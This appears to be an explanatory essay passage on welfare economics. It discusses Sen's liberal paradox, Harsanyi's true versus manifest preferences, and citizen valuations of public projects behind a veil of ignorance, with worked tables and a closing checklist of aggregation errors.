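If we ignore external preferences, we may choose an outcome that everyone likes less than some alternative. Sen showed this in 1970 with an example about a prude, a lewd reader and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would rather nobody read it, but would sooner read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but would rather Prude read it, because he would enjoy Prude's discomfort even more. If we count only each person's preference about his own reading, Lewd gets the book, though both would rather Prude read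 it.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Suppose people may decide for themselves what to read. Lewd reading the book must then rank above nobody reading it, because Lewd prefers to read it and the two outcomes differ only in whether Lewd does. Likewise, nobody reading it must rank above Prude reading it. But both of them prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it. If we respect this unanimous preference as well as their liberty, the ranking is circular. If we count only personal preferences, Lewd reads the book and Prude doesn't, though both would prefer the reverse.

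Sen concluded that a unanimous preference should sometimes give way when it depends on people wanting to meddle in each other's choices. Someone may want to stop another person reading a book more than they want to avoid reading it themselves, but Sen and Williams argue that the stronger desire needn't be more important morally.

Allan Gibbard replied that people can give up their rights. Prude could agree to read the book if Lewd agrees not to, and both would be happier with the deal. Sen answered that Lewd couldn't check that Prude had really read it, and that either of them might refuse because they believe in minding their own business. Chang points out that someone who refuses for that reason doesn't prefer the deal, all things considered, so there is no unanimous preference to violate. Chang is right if preferences are total rankings. Sen could keep the conflict only by judging what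 people want by what would make them happier.

Kaplow and Shavell argue more broadly that any measure of social welfare that considers more than people's utility will sometimes recommend something worse for everyone, so we shouldn't filter preferences at all. Chang instead proposes giving unanimous preferences priority and filtering only when people disagree. The bigots' prejudice then doesn't count, because their victims object, but Prude and Lewd can make their bargain. Chang accepts that this rule breaks some conditions theorists usually impose on measures of social welfare.

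### Cravings, plans and who decides

A similar question arises when one person's preferences conflict over time. Mara plans the day before not to smoke, but when the evening comes, her present bias leads her to smoke. An analyst valuing a tobacco tax would count each cigarette it prevented as a loss to her based on her purchases, but as a gain based on her plans.

Harsanyi thought we should count what he called true preferences, the ones a person would have with all the relevant facts, after the most careful reasoning and in the state of mind best suited to rational choice. Manifest preferences, the ones people act on, may reflect false beliefs, careless thinking or strong emotion. Tony's mistaken choice of pizzeria reflected a manifest preference.

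The correction is easy to accept in Tony's case, because he would thank anyone who told him his favourite was open. But Mara already knows the facts about smoking, so to discount her craving we have to decide that a craving is a bad state of mind in which to choose. It may be, but a passing want isn't always a mistake. A thirsty person isn't wrong to want water, though the want passes within minutes. And someone who resolves in a gloomy mood to give up all pleasures may be reasoning no better than Mara does in the evening.

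Harsanyi insisted that the final criterion must still be the person's own preferences. He suggested that we may correct someone's preferences if they would approve once they understood the possible mistakes and their consequences. This doesn't allow a doctor to correct a patient's preferences simply because the doctor thinks health matters more than pleasure. But nobody can observe what Mara would want after perfect reflection, so whoever estimates it has considerable power over her. John Stuart Mill was stricter, and held that a person's own good never justifies forcing them to act differently.

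Mara can settle some of this herself, as the phone users did when they set their own daily limits. She is on both sides of the conflict, so she can consent to the restriction, whereas the victims of prejudice never agree to the majority's wishes. Her answer may still depend on when we ask. If she sets a limit in the morning, requiring a day's notice to cancel it favours her plans, while letting her cancel it on the spot favours her cravings. The limit's designer has to choose which to favour, but can give her a say by letting her set the notice period too.

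### Valuing projects as a citizen

In a recent model, Beeson and colleagues try to count people's concern for others without counting it twice. They ask what people would want society to spend if they were equally likely to be anyone in it. They compare this citizen valuation with a private valuation, which covers only people's own benefits, and a social valuation, which includes concern for others. People make the social valuation knowing their own position in society.

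Suppose three people with different incomes can have a project that benefits them by £600 in total. Each gives the others' benefits and money a weight of 0.2. The total of their valuations depends on how we ask them:

| Who benefits and who pays | Private | Social | Citizen |
|---|---|---|---|
| The richest benefit most and pay most | £600 | £602 | £600 |
| The poorest benefit most, the richest pay most | £600 | £558 | £600 |

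An analyst using social valuations would reject the second project at a cost of £580, although its benefits are worth more than that. The error arises because people judge the project by their own share of the tax. It doesn't arise because poor people need the money more, since the model assumes that an extra pound is worth the same to everyone.

The citizen valuation also adapts to the kind of concern people have. If everyone gives others' benefits from the project a weight of *a* and others' money a weight of *m*, the most that each citizen would have a society of *N* people spend is the total benefit multiplied by

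(1 + (*N* − 1)*a*)/(1 + (*N* − 1)*m*).

When *a* and *m* are both 0.2, this fraction is 1 and the limit is £600, as Bergstrom's argument implies. If people care about others' benefits but not others' money, as in Jones-Lee's case, the limit rises to £840. If they care about others' money but not their benefits, it falls to £429. Private valuations stay at £600 in all three cases. Each citizen's limit has equal influence on the total, whereas social valuations give more influence to people who pay more tax.

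The Harvard Center for Health Decision Science's *Preferences Behind a Veil of Ignorance* reports that a laboratory experiment and a field survey found the method feasible and less biased. But people who imagine being someone else may still keep their own prejudices. Suppose that in a town of 10,001 people, a citizen gives benefits to one unpopular resident a weight of −0.001. This citizen has one chance of being that resident and 10,000 chances of being someone who slightly resents them, so each pound of benefit to the resident counts as 1 − 10,000 × 0.001 = −9. Not knowing one's own position removes favouritism towards oneself but not malice towards others, so citizen valuations may still need a filter like Harsanyi's.

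### A checklist for errors

Most of these errors show in the result, and an analyst can check for them by changing one thing and adding up the preferences again.

| Error | How it shows itself |
|---|---|
| Counting concern for others' benefits but not for their costs | The project passes, but everyone is worse off once they share the bill |
| Leaving out concern for others' safety when people care about nothing else in others' lives | The project fails, but everyone would vote for the tax to fund it |
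| Counting affection when people compete for the same thing | The winner changes if two people swap friends but keep their own needs |
| Counting malice | The result turns against the victims as more hostile people join the count |
| Ignoring external preferences even when people agree | Everyone would trade the chosen outcome for another |
| Treating a craving as a considered preference, or the reverse | The result changes with the time of day at which people choose |
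| Not saying who else will pay | People's valuations change when they learn how others will share the cost |
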